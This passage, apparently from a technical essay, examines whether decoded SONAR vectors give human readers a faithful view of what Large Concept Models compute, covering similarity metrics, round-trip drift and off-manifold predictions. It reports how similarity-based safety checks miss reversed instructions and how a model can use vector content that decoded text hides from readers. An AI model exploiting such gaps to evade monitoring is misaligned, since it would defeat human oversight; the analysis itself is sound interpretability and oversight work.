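| Version | Same meaning? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| one can embed in French and decode in English | original | 100 |
| one can embed in English and decode in French | no | 50 |
| you can encode French text and get English text back | yes | 0 |
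| can be decoded into French and encoded into English | no | 0 |

The clean reversal keeps all nine words, seven of eight word pairs, three of seven triples and one of six four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is (1 × 7/8 × 3/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.5. The accurate rewording shares no word pair with the original and scores zero. SONAR's actual output also scores zero. BLEU therefore ranks a reversal above a good paraphrase, and scores the paraphrase no higher than a real error. Longer texts rarely score zero, but their scores have the same weakness.

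### Similarity between embeddings

Cosine similarity between sentence vectors can stay high even when a single word changes the sentence's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, using a long sentence that says funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negated sentence scored as the closer match.

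That is only one sentence, but Frias (2026) found the same pattern in a wider audit of other encoders. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* examines software that uses the cosine similarity of two texts to decide whether they mean the same thing. The audit covered nine encoder configurations, none of them SONAR. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a faithful rewording gets a higher similarity score than one that changes the meaning. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the altered text always scores higher.

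People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but most of the words to restate it. When Frias compared pairs of this kind, AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every reversal looked closer to the original than every faithful restatement did. When reversals and restatements shared equally many words with the original, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. In a direct comparison of full reversals with paraphrases at matched overlap, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. The similarity score therefore responds to meaning, but a large difference in wording can outweigh that response. Each group had only ten pairs, so these figures are rough.

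Frias also audited a deployed safety check that was supposed to raise an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarms for 56 instructions with altered meanings, all of which scored at least 0.83. In one of them, "Withhold the study drug" had become "Administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.96. The measure did even worse on quantities and on "must" weakened to "should" than it did on negation. Its weakness on quantities makes it a poor way to check a chain of calculations.

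As Barrault and colleagues added more noise to SONAR vectors, the BLEU score of the decoded text fell faster than its cosine similarity to the original, measured with an unrelated encoder. From these two curves alone, we can't tell whether the decoder reworded the sentences but kept their meaning, or changed their meaning in ways that did little to lower the similarity score.

### Negation and roles are often in the vector

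A reversed sentence can score as highly similar to the original even if the encoder captured the reversal. Cosine similarity reduces two long vectors to a single number, so a difference that a decoder could use may barely affect the score.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined negation in the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" left a difference about 31% as long as a typical vector. These differences pointed in broadly similar directions across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper concludes that the encoders represent negation, and that the models' failure to handle it comes from how the vectors are compared for similarity.

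Similar evidence suggests that embeddings represent a word's role systematically. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained models to reconstruct the embeddings of simple sentences from a list of each sentence's subject, verb and object. It held back certain pairings of word and role for testing, so "coach", for example, never appeared as a subject during training. The reconstruction still worked on sentences with these unseen pairings.

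Neither study used SONAR. A direct test could use the design of *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), which compares a sentence such as "the lawyer saved the author" with two variants. The first, "the author was saved by the lawyer", describes the same event with different grammar. The second, "the author saved the lawyer", swaps the roles without changing the grammar. If the original's SONAR vector were closer to the second variant's than to the first's, cosine similarity would have failed to reflect the roles. Decoding all three vectors would show whether they encoded the roles anyway.

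Janeiro and colleagues trained Omnilingual SONAR on near-identical sentences with different meanings, so its similarity scores should be a better guide than the original SONAR's to whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### Asking whether one sentence follows from the other

An entailment model takes two sentences and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions tests whether the decoded sentence is a paraphrase as defined above. If the original entails the decoded sentence but the decoded sentence doesn't entail the original, the decoder has probably dropped a detail. If neither entails the other, the decoder has probably changed a detail.

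Entailment is the right thing to check, but the models that check it make mistakes. Frias tried an entailment model as a replacement for cosine similarity. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of examples and 0.53 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on a set written separately. The second set is small, but a check that fails on sentences by a different author is a poor basis for trusting a transcript. Frias also cites earlier work showing that the standard entailment datasets contain so little negation that a model can ignore it and still score well.

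General-purpose language models can make the same judgement, and they do well when the difference is clear. Kersting and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to judge whether passages of US federal regulations supported 160 answers, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 98.6% when cases of partial support were left out. When it had to choose among four labels, including partial support, it matched the human labels only 69% of the time. Small losses of meaning often fall under partial support.

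Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a similar weakness in general similarity measures used to judge edited documents. These measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in scores from checks built for each type of document. Those checks first extract the facts, such as a recipe's ingredients, amounts and steps. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 therefore lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't change it.

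An auditor of an LCM could do something similar by extracting the numbers, names, negations and roles from the original and decoded sentences and comparing them item by item. This works only for round trips that start from a real sentence, because a predicted vector has no original text to compare with. That is one reason to study the decoder's errors on real sentences first.

### When errors accumulate

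Paraphrase drift is the gradual change in a sentence that can result from repeatedly decoding and re-encoding it. Meta's LCM uses continuous inference, so a person who decodes each vector once sees each sentence reworded at most once.

Under re-encoded inference, each round trip can add to the damage. Suppose a chain of reasoning has to carry a detail through 20 steps, and each round trip preserves it with probability 0.98. If the losses are independent, the detail survives with probability

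0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so it is lost in about a third of such chains. For comparison, a reader who decodes 20 separate vectors once each also has about a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one error, but any particular sentence is still right 98% of the time.

The 20-step calculation applies only when each step restates the detail from the one before. A running total is a good example, because each new sentence updates the last figure. The bridge's closing time is different. It stays in the model's context as the encoding of the dispatcher's own sentence, and a later step can use it directly without any of the intermediate round trips.

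How often an LCM restates earlier material therefore matters. Barrault and colleagues report a measure related to this, which they call "paraphrasing" or PAR, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of the decoder's rewording. It takes the greatest cosine similarity between the predicted vector and any earlier vector in the document, and divides it by the same figure for the true next sentence:

PAR = max cos(x̂ₙ, xₘ) / max cos(xₙ, xₘ), for m < n

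A PAR above 1 means that the prediction resembles something earlier in the document more than the real continuation does. The Two-Tower model scored 2.27 on web pages. The calculation uses only vectors, so replacing the decoder would not change the result. The score suggests that the model repeats itself, but it does not measure how accurately the decoder renders each repetition.

### Measurements of repeated rewriting

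Several studies have put text through long chains of rewriting, though with ordinary language models instead of SONAR. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news sentence reported that a court had fined a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language and Llama-3.1-8B as the translator, the sentence had become one about a bus receiving a $50,000 fine by the tenth round. By the fiftieth, the figure was still $50,000, but the bus was receiving it as compensation.

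The rate of loss depended heavily on the language and the settings. Llama lost facts more than four times as fast when translating news articles through Thai as through French. When Mohamed and colleagues set the model to almost always choose the most probable word, translating through French caused a slight loss in the first two rounds and hardly any afterwards. In a harder chain that mixed two models and passed through both French and Thai, only 6% of the facts in the text still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100.

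Repeated paraphrasing can also settle into a loop. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times, each time starting from the previous result. The versions soon began to alternate, each resembling the one two rounds earlier. Translating back and forth produced the same pattern. The loop may begin after an error, so stable wording doesn't prove that the meaning was preserved. Wang and colleagues checked meaning with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, so they could have missed a reversal of meaning.

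Laban and colleagues provide figures to compare with the simple calculation. They had 19 models make demanding edits to documents and then undo them, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. The table compares each model's measured score after ten round trips with the score predicted from its result after one, assuming the same proportional loss every time.

| Model | After 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
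|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

All four models did better than predicted, probably because the most fragile details disappear first and the remaining ones are more likely to survive later round trips. But Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip and finished 16 points apart, so one round trip doesn't reliably predict the result of a long chain. These scores measure how similar whole documents are, not how likely a single fact is to survive, and newer models may do better.

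SONAR might behave more like the low-randomness chain through French. Its decoder's output already uses wording the decoder favours, so a second round trip should change the phrasing less than the first, though this is a guess. Even if it is right, later round trips would copy a wrong digit just as accurately as the right one.

### Decoding one vector into several languages

A SONAR vector doesn't fix the output language, so a reader can decode it into English, French and Spanish and compare the results. If the English text is "The van blocked the truck" but the other two versions have the truck blocking the van, at least one version must be wrong, so the reader has reason to distrust that sentence. The check needs no original text, so it can be used on an LCM's predicted vectors.

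Some disagreements only reflect differences between languages. Spanish, for instance, normally marks a driver as male or female, so the decoder has to pick one even if the vector doesn't specify the driver's gender. Disagreements over things that every language can express, such as numbers, negation and who did what, deserve more weight.

Agreement between translations is weaker evidence. It makes it less likely that the meaning we read is an accident of English phrasing, but Duquenne and colleagues trained a single decoder for all 200 languages, and it uses most of its weights for every language. Suppose the decoder swaps two roles in 2% of sentences in each language. If the errors in three languages were independent, all three translations would be wrong together in 0.02³ of cases, or one in 125,000. If the swap came from a part of the network that all three languages share, they could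 be wrong together in up to 2% of cases. The true rate is probably between the two, and without measuring it we can't say how much to trust three matching translations.

The choice of languages also matters. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated English passages through sequences of languages and back. On a quality scale where 80 or more generally means a faithful translation, open-weight models scored above 88 for languages with plenty of training text and below 50 for languages with little. These were general-purpose models, but SONAR also does better in well-resourced languages. Decoding into a poorly resourced language would therefore raise many false alarms. Closely related languages such as French and Spanish may share the same mistakes.

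Using a separately trained decoder would be a stronger check than decoding into more languages with the same decoder. The English decoder that Barrault and colleagues trained with noise is only a partial substitute, because they trained it from SONAR's own decoder. A team could instead train an unrelated language model to decode SONAR vectors. If both decoders then produced the same number or negation, a shared fault would be a much less likely explanation.

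## Predicted vectors that correspond to no sentence

The losses and rewordings described so far occur when decoding the vector of a real sentence. An LCM predicts the vectors it decodes, and a predicted vector may not correspond to any sentence. The decoder still produces text from it, so a reader can't see the problem in the transcript.

### A cloud of points

Barrault and colleagues remark that all sentences below a given length form "a cloud of points rather than a real continuous distribution" in SONAR space. There are finitely many such sentences, and the encoder maps each to one vector. The coordinates can vary continuously, so a small step away from a sentence's point almost always leads to a vector that corresponds to no sentence.

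A rough count shows how sparsely sentence embeddings fill the space. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 200 characters, nearly all of them gibberish. If we divide each of the 1,024 coordinates into ten steps, the space has 10¹⁰²⁴ cells, so at most one cell in 10⁶²⁴ can contain the embedding of one of these strings.

No prediction will exactly match a sentence's embedding, and validity doesn't require an exact match. The decoder writes the same sentence for a region of vectors around that sentence's embedding. If a prediction lands close to the embedding, the decoded sentence has almost the same vector as the one the model produced. A prediction far from every sentence's embedding is off-manifold, meaning that it lies away from the region occupied by the embeddings of real sentences. The decoder still writes something, but the embedding of that text lies some distance from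 the prediction.

SONAR's training gives little control over the space between unrelated sentences. Barrault and colleagues note that the training keeps sentences with very similar meanings close together but guarantees nothing about sentences that are only loosely related. The midpoint between "The truck leaves at four" and "The truck departs at four" probably decodes to one or the other, but we have no reason to expect the same of the midpoint between two different plans for the truck.

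### Why regression leads to averages

Training by regression pushes an LCM toward these in-between places. Suppose that the dispatcher's note has two equally likely continuations, and that their vectors a and b have length 1 and lie at right angles. The model can predict one of them or their mean, m = (a + b)/2. The expected squared errors are:

Predicting a: ½ · 0 + ½ · ‖a − b‖² = ½ · 2 = 1.0

Predicting m: ½ · ‖m − a‖² + ½ · ‖m − b‖² = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.5

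The mean has half the loss of either vector, although it represents neither plan. It is also shorter, with a length of about 0.71. With ten equally likely continuations at right angles to one another, the mean still has half the loss of any single choice (0.9 against 1.8), and its length falls to 0.32.

*Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) states that a model trained to predict an encoder's vector with a squared-error or cosine loss converges on the average of the possible targets. Hwang and colleagues give the same reason for not training their sentence-level model with squared error.

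An average keeps only what the continuations have in common. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, found a similar pattern when they tried to read a language model's plans. They trained a linear map to predict, from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at a paragraph break, the SONAR vector of the paragraph the model was about to write, and then decoded the predicted vectors. A language model judged that 76% of the decoded texts were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph.

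SONAR caused little of this loss. When the researchers encoded and decoded real paragraphs, the results had an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, compared with 0.55 for paragraphs decoded from predicted vectors. Some details may also have been missing from the hidden states. But when Pochinkov and colleagues put the same states into a copy of Llama with a blank prompt, 15% of the texts it generated contained moderately specific details. The linear map therefore missed some of the information in the states, either because it averaged or because it was too simple to extract that information.

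### Distance before and after decoding

Barrault and colleagues tested each of their models for this problem with the two distances introduced earlier. The first, ℓ2, is the distance from the predicted vector to the vector of the true next sentence. The second, ℓ2-r, is the distance to the same target after the predicted vector has been decoded into text and encoded again. A large gap between the two is a sign that the predictions lie far from real sentence vectors.

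They also reported two measures of whether the prediction suits its context. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentence vectors in a batch that lie further from the prediction than the true next sentence does. Mutual information measures how much the preceding sentences, up to ten of them, help GPT-2 predict the decoded sentence ŝ:

MI = [log p(ŝ | preceding sentences) − log p(ŝ)] / number of tokens in ŝ

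These are the results on ROC-stories, a collection of five-sentence stories.

| Model | ℓ2 | ℓ2-r | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM (regression) | 0.177 | 0.237 | 72.4% | 0.062 |
| One-Tower (diffusion) | 0.236 | 0.236 | 80.2% | 0.977 |
| Two-Tower (diffusion) | 0.233 | 0.231 | 80.6% | 1.137 |
| Quantized, continuous targets | 0.236 | 0.237 | 76.0% | 0.610 |
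| Quantized, discrete targets | 0.240 | 0.246 | 81.1% | 0.682 |

Before decoding, Base-LCM's predictions are the closest to the true embeddings, as we would expect from a model trained to minimize that distance. Decoding increases the distance by a third. It also increases the distance on web pages from C4 (0.204 to 0.261), Wikipedia (0.229 to 0.283) and Gutenberg books (0.207 to 0.264).

Barrault and colleagues suggest that averaging explains the increase, and the increase is about the size that averaging would produce. In the example with ten continuations, a decoder that turned the mean into one of them at random would raise the average distance to the true one from 0.95 to 1.27, a factor of 1.34. The four measured increases are by factors of 1.24 to 1.34. By the same reasoning, the Two-Tower model's larger initial distance is not a defect, because a single predicted continuation is, on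 average, farther from the true one than the mean of them all is.

Mutual information shows most clearly what averaging does to the text. The Two-Tower model scored 1.137, which means that the preceding sentences made each token of its sentence about three times as likely (e¹·¹³⁷ ≈ 3.1). They made almost no difference for Base-LCM, and on C4, where it scored −0.105, they made its sentences slightly less likely. Base-LCM's decoded sentences were still almost as close to the true ones as the Two-Tower model's, at distances of 0.237 and 0.231, so distance in SONAR space barely distinguishes a sentence that belongs in the story from one that doesn't.

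Longer texts show the same difference. After the models were fine-tuned to write stories, Base-LCM scored 0.482 on an automatic measure of coherence that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.938 for the Two-Tower model and 0.984 for a token-level model of similar size.

We can judge these distances by comparing them with the usual distance between sentence vectors. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* reports that the SONAR vectors of a set of video captions had a typical length of 0.264 and a total variance of 0.049. Two captions picked at random would then be about √(2 × 0.049) ≈ 0.31 apart. Captions differ from stories, so this is only a rough guide, but a distance of 0.23 is clearly not small. Much of that distance is unavoidable, because no model can determine which of many reasonable sentences the writer chose.

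### Why a small gap doesn't prove validity

For the Two-Tower model, the two distances differ by only 0.002. It is tempting to conclude that its predictions lie right beside real sentences. But both distances run to the true next sentence, so they don't determine the round-trip residual. By the triangle inequality, they only set limits on it:

|ℓ2 − ℓ2-r| ≤ residual ≤ ℓ2 + ℓ2-r

The average residual must be between 0.060 and 0.414 for Base-LCM on ROC-stories, and between 0.002 and 0.464 for the Two-Tower model. The test therefore proves that decoding moves Base-LCM's vectors, but it can't prove that decoding leaves the Two-Tower model's vectors in place.

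Two opposite effects of decoding could also cancel out. Decoding may move a vector away from the true next sentence by producing the wrong continuation, but it may also move the vector closer by returning it to the region that contains real sentences, including the true one.

One of Barrault and colleagues' experiments shows the second effect on its own. The researchers trained a Two-Tower diffusion model with a noise schedule that covered an unusually wide range of noise levels. On C4, its predictions were 0.307 from the truth before decoding and 0.265 after, so the average residual must have been at least 0.042. On Wikipedia, the distance fell from 0.347 to 0.303.

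That model's schedule also gave the highest contrastive accuracy of all those tested, 80.3% on C4 compared with 75.4% for the default. Its predictions were easier to match to the right sentence even though they were further from it. Under continuous inference, the next step would receive the raw vector, while a reader would see a decoded sentence that is closer to the right one than the vector was.

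The way these models use context may contribute to the problem. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the context, c, and one without it, u. It then combines them using a guidance scale, which Barrault and colleagues usually set to 3:

guided prediction = u + 3(c − u)

The result lies beyond c, on the side away from u. This strengthens the influence of the context, but there may be no sentence in that direction. Raising the guidance scale increased both mutual information and the distance from the ground truth. The researchers rescale the guided vectors, a technique that image generators use to reduce overexposure. They don't report how ℓ2-r changes with the scale, so we can't tell how far guidance pushes predictions off the manifold.

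Measuring the residual would have taken almost no extra work. The researchers had already decoded and re-encoded every prediction to calculate ℓ2-r, so they would only have had to compare the result with the prediction instead of the target.

### How much error a vector can tolerate

An off-manifold vector can still decode to the intended sentence if the error is small enough. Barrault and colleagues' measure of fragility shows how quickly the text loses its meaning as the error grows. For a text w with vector x, they define

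fragility(w) = −E[ score(w, decode(x′)) ]

x′ = denormalize( √(1 − α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε )

Here ε is random noise and α sets its share, from 0 for the original vector to 1 for pure noise. Normalizing puts the coordinates on a common scale, so that the noise doesn't overwhelm those with a small range. The score compares the decoded text with the original, using either BLEU or the cosine similarity between their embeddings from an unrelated encoder. E denotes the average over noise levels and random draws, and the minus sign gives fragile texts higher values.

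The researchers applied this to the 50 million text fragments mentioned earlier, at nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The decoder they had trained on noisy vectors preserved meaning better, so fragility depends on the decoder as well as the vector. Fragility also varied widely between texts, and long texts deteriorated faster than short ones. The distance at which predictions become unreliable therefore varies with the decoder and the text.

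Even the lowest noise level, α = 0.1, disturbs the sentence's vector substantially. The formula multiplies the vector by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32, so the noise has a third of the sentence's weight. The study provides little evidence about smaller errors.

One SONAR user informally tried something similar, adding random noise directly to the vectors. The decoded text began to break down when the noise was more than about half as long as the vector, or when the cosine similarity to the original fell below about 0.9, though this varied a lot from text to text. The thresholds agree, because independent noise half as long as the vector gives a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89.

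If a typical vector has a length of 0.264, the threshold of half that length is about 0.13, and Base-LCM's residual could be above or below it. In the example with ten continuations, decoding usually picks one of the nine wrong ones, which moves the mean almost at right angles to the direction of the truth. If the same holds for Base-LCM's predictions, the residual is about √(0.237² − 0.177²) ≈ 0.16, slightly above the threshold. This estimate combines measurements on different kinds of text, so it can only suggest that the errors are large enough to matter.

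Random noise may also be an easier test than an LCM's real errors. In 1,024 dimensions, random noise is unlikely to point toward any particular alternative meaning, and a decoder can learn to ignore much of it. When an LCM averages plausible sentences, the error points from one toward another. A vector halfway between "The truck will wait at the depot" and "The truck will take the northern road" has no original sentence for the decoder to restore.

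Barrault and colleagues also tried giving fragile sentences less weight when training a Two-Tower model. On C4, contrastive accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, but mutual information fell slightly and the predictions were further from the ground truth both before and after decoding.

### Sampling one continuation

Diffusion reduces averaging by choosing a continuation gradually, over many denoising steps. Each step is also trained on squared error, so when the input is pure noise, the best prediction is still close to the mean of all the continuations. But by chance, the noise is slightly closer to one continuation than to the others. Each step removes a little noise and moves the vector closer to that continuation, which makes it more likely at the next step. After enough steps only one continuation should remain, but if the process is imperfect, the final vector may still be partly an average.

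The mutual information scores suggest that this mostly works. But Barrault and colleagues say that diffusion struggles with text because sentences are discrete, even when represented as vectors.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid averages in a single step by changing how they score predictions. Their model, CALM, predicts one vector for every few tokens. Training draws several predictions x for the same target y and maximizes an energy score:

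E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 · E‖x − y‖

The first term rewards predictions that differ from one another, and the second rewards closeness to the target. In the example with two plans, a model that always predicts the mean scores 0 − 2 × 0.71 = −1.41. A model that picks either plan at random scores higher, at 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71, so averaging is no longer the best strategy.

### Building vectors from standard pieces

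Quantization restricts the model to vectors it can build by adding entries from fixed lists. Barrault and colleagues built 64 of these lists, called codebooks, from 15 million English sentences. Each codebook contains 8,192 vectors. To represent a sentence, a program picks the entry in the first codebook closest to the sentence's vector, subtracts it, then picks the entry in the second codebook closest to what remains, and so on. The sum of the 64 chosen entries approximates the original vector.

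Quantization makes the possible outputs discrete, but the codebooks allow about 10²⁵⁰ combinations, and the model can easily select one that corresponds to no sentence. Quantization also makes the decoding of real sentences less accurate. Even with all 64 codebooks, their BLEU score was only about 70% of the score achieved with unquantized vectors. Training the decoder on quantized vectors recovered some of the difference.

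Barrault and colleagues tested two versions of the quantized model. One predicts the index of the next codebook entry, as an ordinary language model predicts a token. The other predicts a continuous vector and then selects an entry close to it. On C4, their mutual information was 0.359 and 0.715 respectively, well above Base-LCM's −0.105 but below the Two-Tower model's 1.134. They point out that SONAR wasn't designed for quantization, so an embedding space built for that purpose might do better.

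*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* adds each predicted discrete concept to the hidden states of a token-level model, which then generates the next tokens. The concept doesn't have to produce a sentence by itself, so a slightly wrong prediction does less harm, but a person also can't decode the concept into a sentence.

### Making the space more tolerant

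Barrault and colleagues trained a decoder to tolerate noise but kept SONAR's encoder, so the sentence vectors did not change. Shao and colleagues found that the encoder's training matters too. Their first autoencoder reproduced four-token chunks with over 99.9% accuracy, but a slight change to a vector could make the decoder write unrelated tokens. They could not train a useful language model on such vectors.

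They fixed this by training the encoder to produce a range of values for each chunk instead of a single point. During training they also zeroed 15% of each vector's values at random and hid 15% of the input tokens, so the encoder had to store the same information in several places. The new vectors have 128 numbers instead of 10. Accuracy stays above 99.9% with random noise of about 0.3 on each coordinate.

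Other systems show the same benefit. *Cosmos* (2025) reports that diffusion fails to produce good text in a space that isn't smooth, and uses similar training to smooth it. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trained a text space in which reconstruction accuracy is nearly perfect without noise, drops to about 0.92 at moderate noise, and declines gradually after that. SONAR's successors may not match CALM's tolerance for noise, because a whole sentence is much harder to store redundantly than the four tokens in a CALM vector.

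It is still unclear whether Omnilingual SONAR reliably decodes predicted vectors that correspond to no sentence. Janeiro and colleagues gave its decoder extra translation training, but that training starts from the vectors of real sentences, so it doesn't prepare the decoder for errors in a model's predicted vectors.

A tolerant decoder also has a drawback, because the better it repairs bad vectors, the harder it is to tell from the text that a vector was bad. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) describes a decoder built from the language model Gemma 3 that coped well with considerable noise, and credits this to Gemma's own knowledge of text.

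### Training through the decoder

SONAR-LLM, which trains through the frozen decoder, never compares its prediction with the target vector. For a predicted vector ê, it minimizes

L = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | ê, true words before i)

where the sum runs over the words of the true next sentence. A vector halfway between two plans is a poor choice under this loss if the decoder responds to it with words that belong to neither.

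The coherence ratings quoted earlier come from a test by Dragunov and colleagues, in which GPT-4o judged 512 generated stories on four qualities. Each story continued from two given sentences. These are the full scores for the largest models.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
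| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Token-level model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

SONAR-LLM's largest advantage over the diffusion LCM is in grammar and coherence, while the two are almost equal in creativity. We would expect this pattern if the diffusion model's predictions were reasonable in content but decoded badly, but weak predictions could also produce it.

When the models wrote only the third sentence of a story, SONAR-LLM and the token-level model both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real sentence. The diffusion LCM scored 31.2 and the regression LCM 26.1. When slightly larger versions wrote one-sentence news summaries from XSum, the token-level model scored 20.2, SONAR-LLM 18.5 and the diffusion LCM 12.0.

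These results show that SONAR-LLM's vectors decode into better text, but not that the vectors are close to those of real sentences. The loss has no term that requires this, so any vector that makes the decoder write the right words is equally good. When the loss is computed, the decoder is also given the true earlier words at each position, so the vector only has to provide what those words leave uncertain.

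### Vectors that drive a decoder without encoding a sentence

A vector can make a language model write a text without resembling the output of any encoder. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) repeatedly adjusted a single input vector until a frozen Llama-3.1-8B reproduced a chosen text, and succeeded with texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The method even worked for nearly 800 tokens of random words, which have no overall meaning. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also found vectors that made a frozen model generate an exact text.

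Such vectors seem to depend more on the exact tokens than on meaning. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) compared the paths the adjustments took for slightly different versions of a text. Lowercasing the second part, which hardly affects the meaning, markedly changed the path's direction.

SONAR-LLM can adjust its vectors much less freely than these experiments could. The experiments tuned each vector separately for a known text, while SONAR-LLM uses one network for every document and has to predict each vector without access to the target sentence. Its decoder was also trained to decode the vectors of real sentences, so imitating those vectors is probably the easiest way to control the decoder's output.

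SONAR-LLM's stopping rule gives slight evidence that its predicted vectors resemble encoded sentences. The model stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the encoding of "End of sequence.", or after 32 sentences. The sample stories that Dragunov and colleagues print are much shorter than 32 sentences, so the last prediction in each apparently passed that threshold. But "End of sequence." is the easiest sentence to predict closely, because the same sentence ends every training document. Dragunov and colleagues don't report how close the other predictions come to encoded sentences.

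They also tried training the decoder along with the rest of the model. On a task that requires finding a number in a long text, exact answers rose from 21.6% to 41%, while the quality of news summaries hardly changed. Joint training would help with the fragile digits in a chain of reasoning, but it removes the safeguard of a fixed decoder. The decoder can learn a new code that SONAR's encoder doesn't share, and the round-trip residual would then no longer be a fair test.

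Hwang and colleagues train through a frozen decoder and add a second, contrastive loss term, which favors predictions that are more similar to the vector of the true next sentence than to the vectors of other sentences. This should draw predictions toward the vectors of real sentences, but it controls only which vector is most similar, so a prediction can satisfy it while still being some distance from the true vector.

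### Vectors from a video encoder

V-SONAR gives direct evidence of how SONAR's decoder handles vectors that no text encoder produced. It adds a few layers to a video encoder and trains the combination to minimize the squared distance between a video's vector and the SONAR vector of its caption. Many captions could describe the same video, so this objective favors averages for the same reason that Base-LCM's does.

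*Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* compares each video's vector with the encoding of the caption that SONAR decodes from it. Their average cosine similarity is 0.689, slightly higher than the 0.666 between the video's vector and the encoding of the human-written caption. The researchers conclude that decoding causes negligible drift in meaning. When they used the captions as search queries, the correct video ranked first 82.5% of the time with decoded captions and 87.0% with human-written ones.

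The search results show that the decoded captions are about the right videos. But the cosine similarity between the vector and the encoding of its decoded caption is 0.689, which is far from 1 and corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This is the closest published equivalent to a round-trip residual for vectors like these. The human caption is no closer to the vector, so it can't serve as a standard for how completely the decoded caption captures the vector's content.

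The same project found that a contrastive term can make vectors harder to decode. Adding one raised the share of video searches with a correct first result from 49.0% to 52.4%, but lowered the BLEU score of the decoded captions from 38.9 to 38.6. The researchers suggest that the term moved the vectors "off the exact SONAR manifold". The drop is small, but the LCM trained on a wide range of noise showed a similar pattern, getting better at picking out the right sentence while its vectors moved further away.

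In the most informative experiment, researchers gave video vectors to a 7-billion-parameter LCM trained only on English text. They cut videos of one to five minutes into short clips, encoded each clip as a vector, and asked the LCM to summarize the whole video. In one condition, the LCM received the clip vectors directly. In the other, the researchers first decoded each vector into a caption, then encoded the caption again and gave the LCM the resulting vector.

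The LCM wrote better summaries from the original vectors than from the re-encoded captions for short, medium and long videos. As the videos got longer, its scores stayed stable with the original vectors but fell with the re-encoded captions. The researchers infer that the video vectors contain visual information that the captions leave out. Part of the difference may arise because SONAR is poor at encoding a long caption as a single vector. In either case, the LCM could use something in the off-manifold vectors that was lost when they were decoded into text and re-encoded, and a person who read only the captions could not have known what it was.

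## What the decoder adds or leaves out

SONAR's decoder is a language model, so its output depends on both the vector and the decoder prior, which is the decoder's learned bias toward likely sentences. If a detail comes from the prior but the reader attributes it to the vector, the readout fails the sourcing condition. This can happen even when the vector lies close to a real sentence.

### How the prior affects a sentence

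At each position in a sentence, the decoder uses the vector z and the tokens it has already written to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole sentence s is the product of these:

p(s | z) = p(s₁ | z) × p(s₂ | z, s₁) × p(s₃ | z, s₁, s₂) × …

Bayes' rule separates the two influences on that probability:

p(s | z) ∝ p(s) × p(z | s)

Here p(s) is the prior, the probability of the sentence without any vector, and p(z | s) measures how well the vector fits the sentence. Training rewards the decoder for probabilities that agree with this calculation, though the decoder doesn't carry it out explicitly.

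Take the dispatcher's truck again, and suppose only two sentences are possible. Sentence A is "The driver parked the truck by the river" and sentence B is "The driver parked the truck on the river." A has a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01. The LCM predicts a vector that fits B 20 times as well as it fits A. The probability of B is then

p(B | z) = (0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.2 / 1.19 ≈ 0.17

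The vector has raised the probability of B from 1% to 17%, but A is still at 83%, so the decoder writes A.

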